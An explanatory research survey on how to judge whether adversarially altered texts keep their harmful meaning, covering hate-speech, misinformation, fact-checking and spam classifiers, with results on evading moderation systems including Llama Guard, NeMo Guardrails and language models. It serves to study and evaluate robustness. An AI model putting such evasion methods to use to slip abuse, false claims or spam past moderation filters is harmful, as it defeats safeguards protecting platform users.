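Training on altered texts helped a great deal, but filtering them first made little difference. With filtered data, DistilBERT's miss rate was 2 points lower and detoxify's was 0.3 points higher, and both differences might disappear in another training run. The test texts had been through the same filter, which should, if anything, have favoured the filtered data. Filtering probably mattered little because it only reduced the share of wrongly labelled texts from about 11% to 6%, and classifiers can usually tolerate some wrong labels.

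The false alarms suggest that the classifiers had partly learned to treat alteration itself as toxic. Adding harmless altered texts to the training data corrected most of this. (Detoxify's false-alarm figures match whole numbers out of 126, so they probably come from a very small test set.)

Validity matters more when TaeBench is used as a test. Mistakes in the test may make up a larger share of a classifier's apparent errors the better the classifier is. NeMo Guardrails, the best of four moderation systems, missed 8.94% of the altered Wikipedia comments. But people judged about 5.8% of TaeBench's texts non-toxic, and if NeMo Guardrails correctly let all of those through, it really missed only about 3.1% of the texts. The same correction makes little difference to the result for Llama Guard, another system, which missed 77.22%.

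The results also need a baseline. OpenAI's moderation service missed 21.68% of the altered Wikipedia comments, but it missed 24.10% of the unaltered toxic ones, so the first figure alone is not evidence that the attack worked.

### Why raters disagree about abuse

All these ratios are calculated as if the human verdicts were correct, but people disagree about hate speech for reasons other than carelessness. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts and then measured their beliefs. The more strongly people endorsed racist beliefs, the less racist they found posts prejudiced against Black people. The correlation was −0.57, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. People who thought that hate speech does real harm gave higher ratings (0.53), and conservatives gave lower ones (−0.44).

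The rater's race mattered much less. On average, Black participants rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59. A racially mixed panel may therefore still have heavily skewed views.

A reader could take several of those posts as mere opinion, and people would probably agree more about open slurs. This is a problem for validity because an attack may turn open abuse into something subtler. Judgments of the altered text will then depend much more on who is on the panel than judgments of the original did.

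Annotators' training and experience also affect their judgments. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, cites earlier research which found that amateurs label more text as hate speech than experts do, even when both groups receive training.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines disagreements in HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. On 42.6% of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

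The researchers slightly overstate the pattern when they call this a concentration at the boundary between hate and offence, because in the other 57.4% of disputed posts, at least one worker saw nothing wrong. "Offensive" is also the middle label, so people can confuse it with the label on either side, and it would be involved in the most disagreements even if raters made only small random errors.

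The better evidence comes from the words that workers marked to justify their labels. When two workers disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, they usually marked much the same words, and some pairs marked identical ones. That suggests they understood the post the same way but set different thresholds for hate. It isn't conclusive, because two people will probably mark the same word when a short post contains only one rude word.

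These disputes affect attack experiments before anyone alters a text. Attack programs normally start with posts that the target classifier labels correctly. Muhumuza and colleagues' ordinary classifier correctly labeled 80% of the undisputed posts and 58% of the disputed ones. About half of the test posts were disputed, so roughly 42% of the posts that qualified for an attack would have had a disputed label.

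### What a majority vote hides

Suppose all three raters call a post hateful, but only two still do after the alteration. The majority label stays the same, so a study that reports only majority labels will not show that one rater changed their judgment.

A majority vote can also show a change where there was none. If 60% of all potential raters would call a text hateful, a random panel of three will call it hateful about 65% of the time, by the formula for majority votes given earlier. Two separate panels will reach opposite verdicts about 46% of the time. If one panel judges the original and another judges the altered version, much of the apparent gain or loss could be due to chance in which raters were picked.

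Having the same people judge both the original and the altered text should help, because a rater with a high threshold for hate applies it to both. The study can then report how many raters changed their label, and in which direction. Raters' beliefs still affect the result, since some alterations will cross one rater's threshold and not another's, but readers can at least see how the raters split.

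Few hate-speech datasets make it easy to judge whether an altered text is still hateful. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found 48 that settled disagreements between raters by simple majority and 9 that discarded disputed texts. More than half of the datasets surveyed gave no information about who the raters were.

According to the survey, a single label also makes sense when all annotators apply one definition, because any disagreement is then a mistake or a gap in the definition. When annotators give personal opinions, as in the study by Sap and colleagues, disagreement is part of the result. To judge validity, a platform enforcing a written rule would need a shared definition, while a researcher studying whether an altered insult still hurts would need personal opinions.

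Muhumuza and colleagues propose replacing the labels "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of harm, for example from 1 to 5. A scale would show when an insult has been weakened much better than two labels do. However, a single scale would combine the severity of the abuse with its target, so raters would still need a separate question about the target.

### Texts with a known label

Röttger and colleagues avoid most of these disputes by writing the texts themselves. HateCheck consists of 29 sets of short messages, each testing one ability. The messages in 18 sets are hateful, while those in the other 11 resemble hate but are not hateful. The researchers chose the sets after reviewing earlier work and interviewing 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate. Most messages come from templates with a gap for the name of a group of people, so the writers know whom each message targets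 and whether it is an attack.

To check the labels, the researchers had five trained raters read each of 3,901 messages. At least four raters agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of them. The researchers dropped the other 22 messages, along with others made from the same templates, which left 3,728. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was 0.93.

Röttger and colleagues deliberately left out contested material, so their results don't show that people agree about hate speech in general. They included no test for humour, for instance, because whether a joke is hateful depends too much on the reader's values.

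Five groups contain a total of 760 hateful messages with altered spelling, which serve as a small attack experiment whose validity is already settled. Google's Perspective missed about 24% of them, compared with 1.4% of plainly worded expressions of hatred. The spelling changes were fixed in advance and not tailored to any classifier, so a program that searches for a classifier's weaknesses would probably cause it to miss more.

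A classifier can seem hard to fool because it wrongly flags harmless messages. In the harmless groups, Perspective correctly labelled only 15.6% of messages that quoted hate to condemn it, and 3.8% of messages such as "No [group] deserves to die". If an attack turned abuse into either kind of message, Perspective would rarely change its label, even though the new message would be harmless.

These tests don't transfer easily between languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages and leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. It also had to adapt the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) reports that Multilingual HateCheck contains 36,582 messages, all written by native speakers.

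### Altered abuse in Chinese and Korean

Recent work on Chinese mostly concerns changes to how characters are written, rather than to word choice. If readers can recover the original characters, they also recover the abuse, its target and its severity. A legibility test can then largely replace a validity test, but not when a program replaces "idiots" with "geeks".

In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) altered 2,533 toxic sentences in eight ways, and four native speakers helped to check the results. The altered sentences averaged 3.94 out of 5 for readability, and the researchers discarded any that scored below 3. They kept 20,087 of a possible 20,264 texts, so the check apparently removed fewer than 1%.

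Readability is weaker evidence of preserved meaning for some of the eight methods than for others. One method replaces a word with the first letters of its pronunciation, and Yang and colleagues note that this makes the phrase for killing someone look the same as the word for "birthday". As with "man" and "ban", a reader can find the altered text clear and still take it for the wrong word.

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could recover the original characters from altered ones. Two people saw 572 altered characters without context and named the original correctly 99.13% of the time. But when two people labelled the 980 source messages, their agreement was poor (kappa 0.333). This is good evidence that the altered characters were readable, but much weaker evidence that the source messages were labelled correctly. The researchers later reviewed the disagreements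 and settled on one label for each message.

Their four labels help judge what an alteration does. "Hostile" means an attack on a social group, "abusive" means an attack on an individual or similar abuse, "benign" includes quotation and condemnation, and "context-dependent" is for messages too vague to judge. An alteration that turned hatred of a group into a personal insult would change the label from "hostile" to "abusive". The headline rates of misses and false alarms would not change, though, because Wang and colleagues merge "hostile" and "abusive" into one harmful class when calculating them.

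In a test of 12 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, altering the characters in messages raised the rate of missed harmful messages by 6.1 percentage points and the rate of false alarms by 4.7. The models still judged correctly 75.7% of the messages they had got right in their original form. Changes to the words that carried the abuse hurt performance more than changes to the surrounding words, although people could presumably read both about equally well.

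*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) pairs each toxic Korean text with a neutral version and includes altered counterparts. The dataset is meant for training and testing detection and detoxification, but the pairs could also help raters judge validity. A rater could say which of the two versions an altered text matches, which is easier than judging whether the text is toxic.

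Programs produced the altered texts in these Chinese and Korean collections. *ContiGuard* (2026), a paper on defending toxicity detectors, also uses NoisyHate, a collection of alterations that people made. These are less likely to have lost their meaning by accident, but raters still have to check them, because a crowdworker may not understand a disguise that a forum's regular users recognize at once.

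## How is validity judged for fake news and false claims?

Readers can usually recognize an insult from the text alone, but they often can't tell a false claim from a true one that way. For example, "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" is false because Peter Yates directed the 1968 thriller and D'Antoni produced it, but a reader would have to know that already or look it up.

Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, use this claim to show that altering a false claim can leave it false or make it true. In the table, the versions with "There is" and "not" are theirs, and the other three illustrate other possible outcomes.

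| Altered claim | True or false? | Same false claim? |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt" | false | yes |
| "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" | true | no |
| "Bullitt is a movie produced by Phillip D'Antoni" | true | no |
| "Bullitt is a movie directed by Alfred Hitchcock" | false | no |
| "Bullitt is a movie admired by Phillip D'Antoni" | the evidence doesn't settle it | no |

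Only the "There is" version is valid. Changing "directed" to "produced" replaces only one word but makes the false claim true. The Hitchcock version is still false, so a classifier that accepts it has made a mistake, but it doesn't help someone who wants people to credit D'Antoni.

If an altered text makes the same claim as a false original, it must also be false, provided the facts haven't changed. But an altered text can also be false without making the same claim, as the Hitchcock version is. A rater who only checks altered claims against the evidence will therefore wrongly accept false claims that differ from the original.

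Comparing the altered claim with the original avoids that mistake, but the rater may still need the facts to judge whether a changed detail matters. Suppose an attack changes "The bridge has been closed since 1990" to "The bridge has been closed since 1991". If the bridge is open, both versions mislead drivers in the same way, and the year hardly matters. If the bridge did close in 1991, the edit has made the claim true. In the contest that Przybyła and colleagues describe, the instructions gave a changed year, name or place as an example of changed meaning. That rule correctly rejects the edit in the second case, but it also rejects it in the first, where the claim is still false and just as misleading.

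### What makes a text "fake" in a dataset

Some datasets label single claims by comparing them with evidence. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* describes 185,445 claims that people wrote and then checked against the introductions of Wikipedia pages. Each claim is labeled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". A false claim can be labeled "not enough info" if the introductions don't mention its subject, so the label shows how the claim relates to the evidence, not whether it is true in general. This makes altered claims easier to check because the evidence stays fixed.

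*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) uses real-world claims that fact-checkers had examined. This makes it closer to the security problem than a test on claims such as film credits, where an error would harm few people. A system gets credit for a claim only if its verdict is right and its evidence is good enough.

Other datasets label texts by their style or by who published them. The table covers the two news collections that Chen and colleagues used and the five tasks in the contest that Przybyła and colleagues describe. The last column is an interpretation of what an attacker would want to keep.

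| Collection | Why a text gets the harmful label | What an altered text should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Wikipedia contradicts the claim | the same false claim |
| COVID-19 tweets | the tweet supports a known false claim | its support for that claim |
| Propaganda | the sentence uses one of 14 manipulation techniques | the technique and its target |
| Rumours | experts judged the first post's source unreliable | the rumour |
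| Biased news | journalists rated the website as hyperpartisan | the slant |
| LUN | the article comes from a satire, hoax or propaganda outlet | depends on the outlet |
| SATNews | the article comes from one of 14 openly satirical websites | the satire |

The COVID-19 task needs particular care because it labels a text's attitude towards a claim. "Garlic cures the virus" counts as misinformation because it supports a false claim, but the question "Does garlic cure the virus?" does not, even though it uses nearly the same words.

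### Satire instead of falsehood

Labels based on an article's source can't show whether an attack has destroyed the article's harmful meaning, because an article from a satirical website still comes from that website however much it is edited. These labels aren't reliable evidence that the original was false either, since a propaganda outlet can mislead people with carefully selected true facts.

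Chen and colleagues define harmful meaning in misinformation as exaggerated and satirical content. Raters who used this definition to judge the validity of fake news would accept some invalid texts and reject some valid ones. However, they can see exaggeration and satire in a text without researching the facts, and the definition suits SATNews if the classifier is meant to recognize satire.

Suppose the original headline is "Mayor heroically abolishes Mondays after epic battle with alarm clock". An attack could change it to "Mayor heroically arrives on time after epic battle with alarm clock", which is still exaggerated but may well be true. A rater looking for satire would accept this harmless headline but reject a version that kept the original false claim in a sober style, even though that version might deceive somebody.

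The choice of definition could change how we interpret Chen and colleagues' results. BERT-Attack, the word-substitution program that scored worst for preserving abuse, fooled their classifier on 30.6% of SATNews articles, while no other program exceeded 4.4%. The researchers collected no human ratings for these articles. They average about 650 words, so the satirical tone could easily survive a few dozen substitutions, but a particular false claim might not, because changing one name is enough to lose it.

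Chen and colleagues cut every text off after 480 words, so the test left out any false claim that came later in an article.

### Building correctness into the score

Fact-checking researchers have a simple way to stop an attack from earning credit for wrongly labelled claims. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues define the potency of an attack $a$ as

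$$\text{Potency}(a) = c_a \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\left(1 - f(\hat{Y}_{s,a}, Y_a)\right)$$

Here $S$ is the set of fact-checking systems under attack, and $f$ is the score of system $s$'s answers $\hat{Y}_{s,a}$ against the labels $Y_a$. The correctness rate $c_a$ is the share of the attack's claims that are grammatical, have the right label and follow the rules of the task. The researchers estimated it by reading about 100 claims from each attack and checking them against the evidence.

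One attack replaced words with synonyms and then translated the sentence into another language and back. The six systems scored 44.24%, 39.44%, 35.64%, 38.24%, 27.83% and 20.72% on the resulting claims, an average of about 34.4%. The average error rate was therefore 65.6%, the highest of any attack in the study. But only 34% of the claims were correct, so the attack's potency was $0.656 \times 0.34$, or about 22.3%.

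Unaltered claims had a potency of 43.5% because the systems often fail without any attack, and potency counts those failures. An attack success rate excludes those failures, so the two measures aren't interchangeable.

The formula also assumes that systems make errors equally often on correct and incorrect claims. This is doubtful, because a system that gives the true answer to a wrongly labelled claim counts as mistaken. If $e_s$ is a system's error rate, the share of claims that are both correct and misjudged must lie between

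$$\max(0,\; e_s + c_a - 1) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(e_s,\; c_a)$$

The last column of the table averages these limits over the six systems. SEARs is a program that learns phrase replacements from a classifier's errors, and the table shows the strongest of its three versions.

| Claims | Average error rate | Correct claims | Potency | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% | 52.7–63.2% |
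| Unaltered | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% | 41.8–44.8% |
| SEARs | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% | 20.3–53.7% |
| Synonyms and translation | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% | 3.2–34.0% |

The hand-written rules beat the unaltered claims whatever we assume, while SEARs may or may not, depending on the assumptions. The synonym attack does worse than the unaltered claims even at the top of its range, although the 34% has a margin of error of about 9 points, enough to bring the two nearly level.

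The automatic attacks failed in ways specific to fact-checking. SEARs often changed "a" to "the" or deleted "only", which would rarely matter in a film review but can make a factual claim false. Even the hand-written rules produced some nonsense, such as turning the claim that *Chinatown*'s producer is a Gemini into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer".

### The FEVER 2.0 contest

*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2019 contest that adopted potency as its official score. Three qualifying teams wrote claims to mislead eight fact-checking systems. Each team could submit up to 1,000 claims, divided equally between the three labels, and the organizers checked every claim.

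The contest overview gives each team's correctness rate and potency. Dividing potency by correctness recovers the average error rate:

| Team | Average error rate | Correct claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NbAuzDrLqg | 79.6% | 64.7% | 51.5% |
| TMLab | 78.8% | 84.8% | 66.8% |
| CUNLP | 68.5% | 81.4% | 55.8% |
| Organizers' rules | 60.3% | 82.3% | 49.7% |

The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) lists the same 78.8% beside TMLab's other two figures. NbAuzDrLqg had the highest error rate by a small margin, but came last of the three teams once correctness was counted. Most of its claims were handwritten, so human authorship did not guarantee correctness. Some of its attacks relied on vague or hedged statements, and some of its attack types broke the contest's rules.

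TMLab used a language model to write its claims, but people then labelled each one and added the evidence. The team therefore didn't have to assume that a claim had kept an earlier label, which probably helps explain its high correctness rate.

*DeSePtion* (2020), a paper by one of the competing teams, describes the adjusted score as the potency of the correct examples, whereas the formula in the overview covers all examples. If the organizers measured errors only on correct claims before multiplying, the result requires no assumption about how errors are spread. Thorne and Vlachos defined their earlier version of the score this way.

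### A correct claim may have lost its lie

Potency is a better measure than a plain error rate, but its correctness rate measures whether the *new* label fits the *new* claim, which is not the same as validity. For example, the true statement that D'Antoni did not direct *Bullitt* counts as correct if the researchers change its label from "refuted" to "supported". A system that rejects this statement has made a mistake worth knowing about, but it has not accepted a false claim.

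In other cases, correctness is stricter than validity. Thorne and colleagues point out that deliberate misspellings would make a claim incorrect under FEVER's rules. But someone spreading a rumour doesn't follow those rules, and a false claim that a bridge is closed keeps its meaning when it is misspelled as "The brigde is closed".

Relabelling can also go wrong when the original claim is false. One of the rules turns "X was born in Y" into "X was never born" and belongs to a group that swaps "supported" and "refuted". This works for a true claim. But if the original gives the wrong birthplace, the new claim is also false, and the rule labels it "supported". Swapping the label of a false claim is correct only if the new claim denies exactly what the original asserted.

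The scores also depend on whether a system finds the right evidence. On average, the eight systems in the contest correctly labelled 43% of TMLab's nine paraphrased claims, but none ever found the correct evidence as well, so they all scored zero. This is a complete failure for a fact-checker that has to justify its verdicts, but a much smaller one for a filter that only has to block false claims.

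### Added words that change the truth

In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) looked for single words that make a fact-checking classifier mislabel almost any claim they are placed in front of. Their program tried words and kept those that pushed the classifier towards a chosen wrong label. On supported claims, the ten words that best produced the label "refuted" lowered the classifier's F1 score from 0.938 to 0.060 on average.

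Many of the strongest words were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody". Atanasova and colleagues argue that these reverse the claim's meaning, so "refuted" becomes the right answer. The basketball example has the same problem, except that the edit there changes whether the text is a threat, and here it changes whether the claim is true.

Their argument works best for "only", which lowered the score to 0.014. "Only Cyprus is a major tourist destination" is grammatical and obviously false. The argument works less well for "nobody", because "Nobody Cyprus is a major tourist destination" isn't a sentence. Some readers would call it meaningless, and others would ignore the stray word and read the original claim. Human ratings could have shown how people understand such texts, but the researchers didn't collect any at this stage.

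They instead gave the program a second goal of keeping the claim similar in meaning, according to a language model. Negations then made up only one or two of the 18 leading words, down from eight. The average F1 score on supported claims was 0.702, so the attack lost about three-quarters of its effect.

The second goal made negations less common but did not guarantee that a claim stayed true. "Never" was still chosen, with an F1 score of 0.048, and the similarity model rated "only" about as close to the original meaning as the average word chosen with this goal.

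These strong results come from making true claims look false. Someone spreading lies needs to make false claims look true, and the attack was weak at this even without the similarity goal. A single added word can easily spoil a true claim but will rarely make a false one look true. On refuted claims, the best words for producing the label "supported" lowered the F1 score only from 0.846 to 0.749, or to 0.778 with the similarity goal.

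### New claims with the old relation to the evidence

Adding a word usually produces a clumsy sentence, so Atanasova and colleagues also trained a language model to write fluent new claims from a piece of evidence and several of the attack words. Each claim was meant to have a chosen relation to the evidence, and another model removed claims that didn't seem to have it.

Two people then labelled the 312 remaining claims, and a third decided the disputed cases. The researchers had aimed for equal numbers of supported, refuted and undecidable claims.

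| Attack words chosen | Intended per label | Supported | Refuted | Not enough info |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without the similarity goal | 52 | 39 | 32 | 85 |
| with the similarity goal | 52 | 67 | 28 | 61 |

Raters found only 28 refuted claims in the set made with the similarity goal, so at least 24 of the 52 claims meant to contradict the evidence did not, even though a model had already screened them. The goal improved the overall match between intended and actual labels, but the set contained fewer false claims than the one made without it.

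The raters often disagreed about the labels (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38), partly because some of the claims were unclear. For example, "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region" is among the refuted claims, but it is hard to say what would make it true.

People had relabelled the claims, so the classifier's errors were measured against human judgments. It scored 0.534 on the claims written without the similarity goal and 0.635 on those written with it, compared with 0.866 on the original claims. These lower scores are good evidence of a weakness in the classifier, but they don't show that any particular lie would get past it, because the program wrote new claims instead of disguising existing ones.

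### Did people agree with the automatic ranking?

Przybyła and colleagues' 2024 contest compared automatic scores with human judgements of preserved meaning. Six teams attacked three classifiers in each of five tasks, for a total of 15 combinations. The official ranking used the BODEGA score, an automatic measure that combines success in fooling the classifier with the altered text's similarity to the original in meaning and spelling.

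The organizers had people check only one combination, the fact-checking claims that fooled a classifier trained to resist attacks. They chose fact-checking because small changes there can reverse the meaning and the label. The fairest comparison uses the automatic scores for that same combination:

| Team | Automatic rank | Human rank for meaning | Rank by adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
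| TextTrojaners | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenFact | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| TurQUaz | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Palöri | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MMU_NLP | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| SINAI | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Human raters ranked the teams in nearly the reverse order of the automatic evaluation. Only TurQUaz and Palöri kept their places, and the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.94, where −1 would be a complete reversal.

The human ranking doesn't account for how often each attack worked, and SINAI's succeeded only half the time. If the teams are ranked by validity-adjusted success rate instead, the correlation with the automatic ranking is still about −0.71. People found the meaning preserved in 7% of TextTrojaners' texts and 99% of SINAI's, while the similarity model gave them average scores of 0.84 and 0.89 out of 1.

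Each pair had one rater from the organizers and one from the competing teams. The overview doesn't say whether contestants could rate their own team's texts, but even if they could, TextTrojaners' texts were still rated poorly.

The reversal may not extend to the other four tasks. In biased news, for example, an attack can replace a few words in a long article without changing its slant, so the word-substitution teams might have done much better with human raters. Many texts in the contest were also harmless before any attack. Only 29% of the propaganda collection and 33% of the rumour collection are labelled harmful, and an attack that fools a classifier on any of the other texts gets a harmless text flagged.

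### Changing the facts and keeping the style

*Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes attacks that deliberately change a news story's content but keep its writing style. They distort details such as times and places, swap the person who did something with the person it happened to, or invent or remove causes.

If the original story is true and the altered one is false, the correct label changes, and the detector fails if it keeps its original answer. The usual formula for the attack success rate compares the detector's answer with the original label, so it would wrongly count a detector that spots the new falsehood as fooled and one that misses it as robust.

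Raters have to confirm that the alteration created a falsehood, because an altered sentence can still be true. For example, "The mayor thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the mayor" may both be true. Omissions are harder still to judge, because a story can mislead even when every remaining sentence is accurate. A rater who checked such a story claim by claim would find nothing wrong.

A detector that looks only at style can't identify a changed fact. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) reports that the researchers who created these distortions proposed a crowdsourced collection of facts about news events as a defence, so that a detector could compare an article's claims with an outside source.

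### Changing the style and keeping the facts

A language model can rewrite a false story in the style of a respectable newspaper. The correct label stays the same as long as the false claims remain. Source labels can't show whether they do, so somebody has to list the claims in the original and look for each one in the rewrite.

The validity standard matters for long articles. Suppose a story contains eight false claims, and a rewrite has an independent 95% chance of keeping each one. All eight survive in about 66% of rewrites ($0.95^8$). If the story depends on one central claim, 95% of rewrites are valid. Researchers therefore need to decide which claims matter before they see the results.

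Rewriting can also attribute a claim to a source, as in Cen and colleagues' example, which attributes a false date for a film to "insider reports". "Reports say that the bridge is closed" is literally true if such reports exist, even when the bridge is open, but most readers will still believe that the bridge is closed. Raters who checked only literal truth would conclude that the false claim was lost. It is better here to check whether readers can recover the original claim, but that isn't enough, because they can also recover it from "Reports that the bridge is closed are false". Raters also have to ask whether the new text still presents the claim as something to believe.

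## How is validity judged for spam, phishing and fake reviews?

An advertisement, or a phishing email that poses as a trusted sender, works only if the reader acts on it, for example by ordering the product or typing in a password. The harmful meaning of these messages is therefore a solicitation, and it includes practical details such as a telephone number. A false rumour can do without such details because it only has to be believed.

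### A checklist for solicitations

A rater can ask three questions about an altered solicitation.

- **Offer or pretext:** does the reader still learn what they would get, or why they supposedly have to act?
- **Action:** does the message still ask them to do it?
- **Contact:** does the link, number or address still lead to the sender?

A message that gets even one "no" on the checklist is usually useless. The table applies the checklist to three altered versions of this invented advertisement: "Handmade blue teapots, half price this week only. Ring 555-0142 to order yours."

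| Altered version | Original words kept | Offer | Action | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Handmade blue teapots, half price this week only. Ring 555-0143 to order yours." | 12 of 13 | kept | kept | lost |
| "Handmade blue teapots, half price last week only. Ring 555-0142 to order yours." | 12 of 13 | lost | kept | kept |
| "Our kiln has been busy all spring, and the shelves are full. Until Sunday, blue teapots cost half what they did. Call 555-0142 and we'll put one aside for you." | 4 of 13 | kept | kept | kept |

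Only the version that keeps the fewest words would still lead people to buy teapots at half price. The "last week" version is borderline, since a few people might ring anyway and pay full price. In the version with the wrong number, every customer who rings would reach a stranger.

Links are just as easy to break. Changing one character in a 25-character web address leaves 96% of it correct, but the link no longer works. A browser won't correct the address the way a reader mentally corrects a misspelt word like "tepots".

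This also makes the contact the easiest item to check. A program can compare the altered address or number with the original character by character, which is more reliable than asking a tired rater to spot a changed digit. The comparison shows only that the contact is unchanged. In an old collection of spam, most of the original links have probably stopped working, so opening them would tell a researcher very little.

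Phishing needs extra care because the pretext has to match what the reader finds after clicking. Suppose an email says "Your library card expires tomorrow" and links to an imitation of the library's sign-in page. If an alteration changes "library card" to "parking permit", the email still has a pretext, an action and a working link. But a reader who clicks the link reaches a library page, and a rater who sees only the email won't notice the mismatch.

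### Labels that record where a text came from

The checklist covers what a message says, but whether a message is spam also depends on whether the recipients asked for it. The same teapot advertisement is ordinary mail when sent to people who signed up for the potter's newsletter, but spam when sent to a million strangers.

In the Enron collection, which Chen and colleagues used, the ordinary emails come from individual users' mailboxes, while the spam comes from separate spam collections. The label therefore records where an email came from. Editing the email doesn't change its source, so the label "spam" remains correct even if a program turns the whole text into something harmless.

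An ordinary label depends on the text, $y = g(x)$, so changing $x$ may change $y$. A provenance label depends instead on the text's origin $o$, so $y = g(o)$ and changing $x$ does not change $y$. If validity means only that the label is still correct, every alteration to a text with a provenance label is valid, and the validity-adjusted success rate equals the unadjusted rate.

Chen and colleagues' two collections of fake reviews have the same kind of label, so a computer-generated review stays computer-generated no matter how a program edits it.

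In one of the two collections, which contains Amazon reviews of luxury beauty products, the harmful class is unverified reviews, about 49% of the total. "Unverified" is a weak sign of fraud, because someone who bought a product in a shop or got it as a present can write an honest review. An attack on such a review may start from a text with no harmful meaning.

### What were the raters of fake reviews judging?

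In Chen and colleagues' study, the attack programs' average scores for fake reviews ranged from 0.45 to 2.00 out of 2. Every program would have scored 2 if the raters had judged only where the reviews came from, so they must have been judging something else.

They seem unlikely to have judged whether the altered review still looked inauthentic, even though Appendix C defines the harmful meaning as "inauthentic and untrue comments". Strange wording makes a review look less authentic, so BERT-Attack, which uses very uncommon replacement words, should have scored well by that standard, but it scored lowest.

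More probably, the raters compared the two reviews and judged whether the new one kept the original's meaning. That would explain why a program that only misspells words got a perfect score. This is a sensible criterion, but it is closer to overall meaning than to harmful meaning, and the instructions that Chen and colleagues describe don't specify which parts of a review matter.

In describing the task, they say that people write fake reviews to lure customers into buying, which suggests a better standard than the one in their appendix. A rater could check whether the altered review still concerns the same product and still recommends it (or still criticizes it, if a competitor ordered the review). For example, "These gloves kept my hands warm all winter" still recommends the gloves if "winter" becomes "January", but not if "warm" becomes "damp".

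### The sender's purpose as a cost

Early research on spam put the sender's interests directly into the mathematics. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, describe spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary gains something when a spam email gets through and pays a cost for every change to it. If $\Delta U$ is the gain from getting the email through and $W(x, x^*)$ is the total cost of turning $x$ into $x^*$, the adversary alters the email only when

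$$W(x, x^*) < \Delta U$$

Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer won't change an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. A later paper, *Adversarial classification* (2018), calls their approach pioneering and describes a similar trade-off in payment fraud. A fraudster who learns that huge transactions attract attention may switch to smaller, more frequent ones, each of which is safer but brings in less money.

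The inequality can express validity if the costs are set correctly. If losing the telephone number makes the teapot advertisement worthless, the cost of losing it must be at least as large as the gain from getting the email through, so that the adversary in the model never removes the number.

The experiments used much simpler scoring. The adversary gained 20 points for getting a spam email through. In one version, it could only add words, losing one point for each. Dalvi and colleagues compare this to a spammer who refuses to change the original content. In another version, the adversary could replace words with synonyms from a dictionary database, again losing one point for each.

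Adding words protects the solicitation well, but giving every synonym substitution the same score doesn't. "Ring" can mean a telephone call or a piece of jewellery, and a synonym list may offer "band" for it. The model assigns one point to changing "Ring 555-0142 to order yours" to "Band 555-0142 to order yours", the same as for replacing "handmade" with "handcrafted".

The results are therefore better evidence about the filter than about working spam. With the lowest of three penalties for blocking ordinary mail, a standard filter missed 94 of 481 spam emails before any alteration, all 481 after the adversary added words, and 408 after it substituted synonyms. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipates the adversary's best move, and it missed only 164 of the emails with synonyms. They report no check by human readers, so some of the 408 missed emails may have been as confusing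 as the one about the band.

### Some words cost more than others

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, come closer to a definition of validity for spam. They start from the email that makes the best sales pitch and measure how far any other version departs from it:

$$a(x^*) = \sum_i a_i\,\left|x^*_i - x^{b}_i\right|$$

In the simplest case, $x^*_i$ is 1 if word $i$ appears in the altered email and 0 if it doesn't, and $x^b_i$ records the same for the best sales pitch. The weight $a_i$ is the penalty for adding or removing that word. Lowd and Meek expect a larger penalty for removing the product's name than for removing most other words. The attacker looks for the version with the lowest total penalty that the filter accepts.

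The scores depend on the weights. If every weight is 1, the teapot advertisement with the wrong number scores 2, for one number removed and one added. The rewritten version about the kiln scores 34, for 9 words removed and 25 added. An attacker who relied on the lower score would choose the advertisement with the wrong number, which nobody can answer.

If the correct telephone number is given a weight of 100 and the rest stays at 1, the order is reversed. The version with the wrong number now totals 101, while the kiln version still totals 34. Like these weights, the checklist picks out the few details that a sender needs to keep.

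Equal weights make the mathematics easier. Lowd and Meek consider filters that add up a score for each word present. They prove that if every word change has equal weight, an attacker with a reasonable number of tries can find an accepted message that changes at most twice as many words as necessary. That message might not sell anything, however, because equal weights treat the product's name like any other word.

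A sum of weights also fails when one detail can substitute for another, whatever the weights. Suppose the potter gives both a telephone number and a postal address. Losing either one does little harm, but losing both ruins the advertisement. If the penalty for each loss is small, the sum for losing both is small too. The checklist handles this case because one of its items is whether the reader has any working way to respond.

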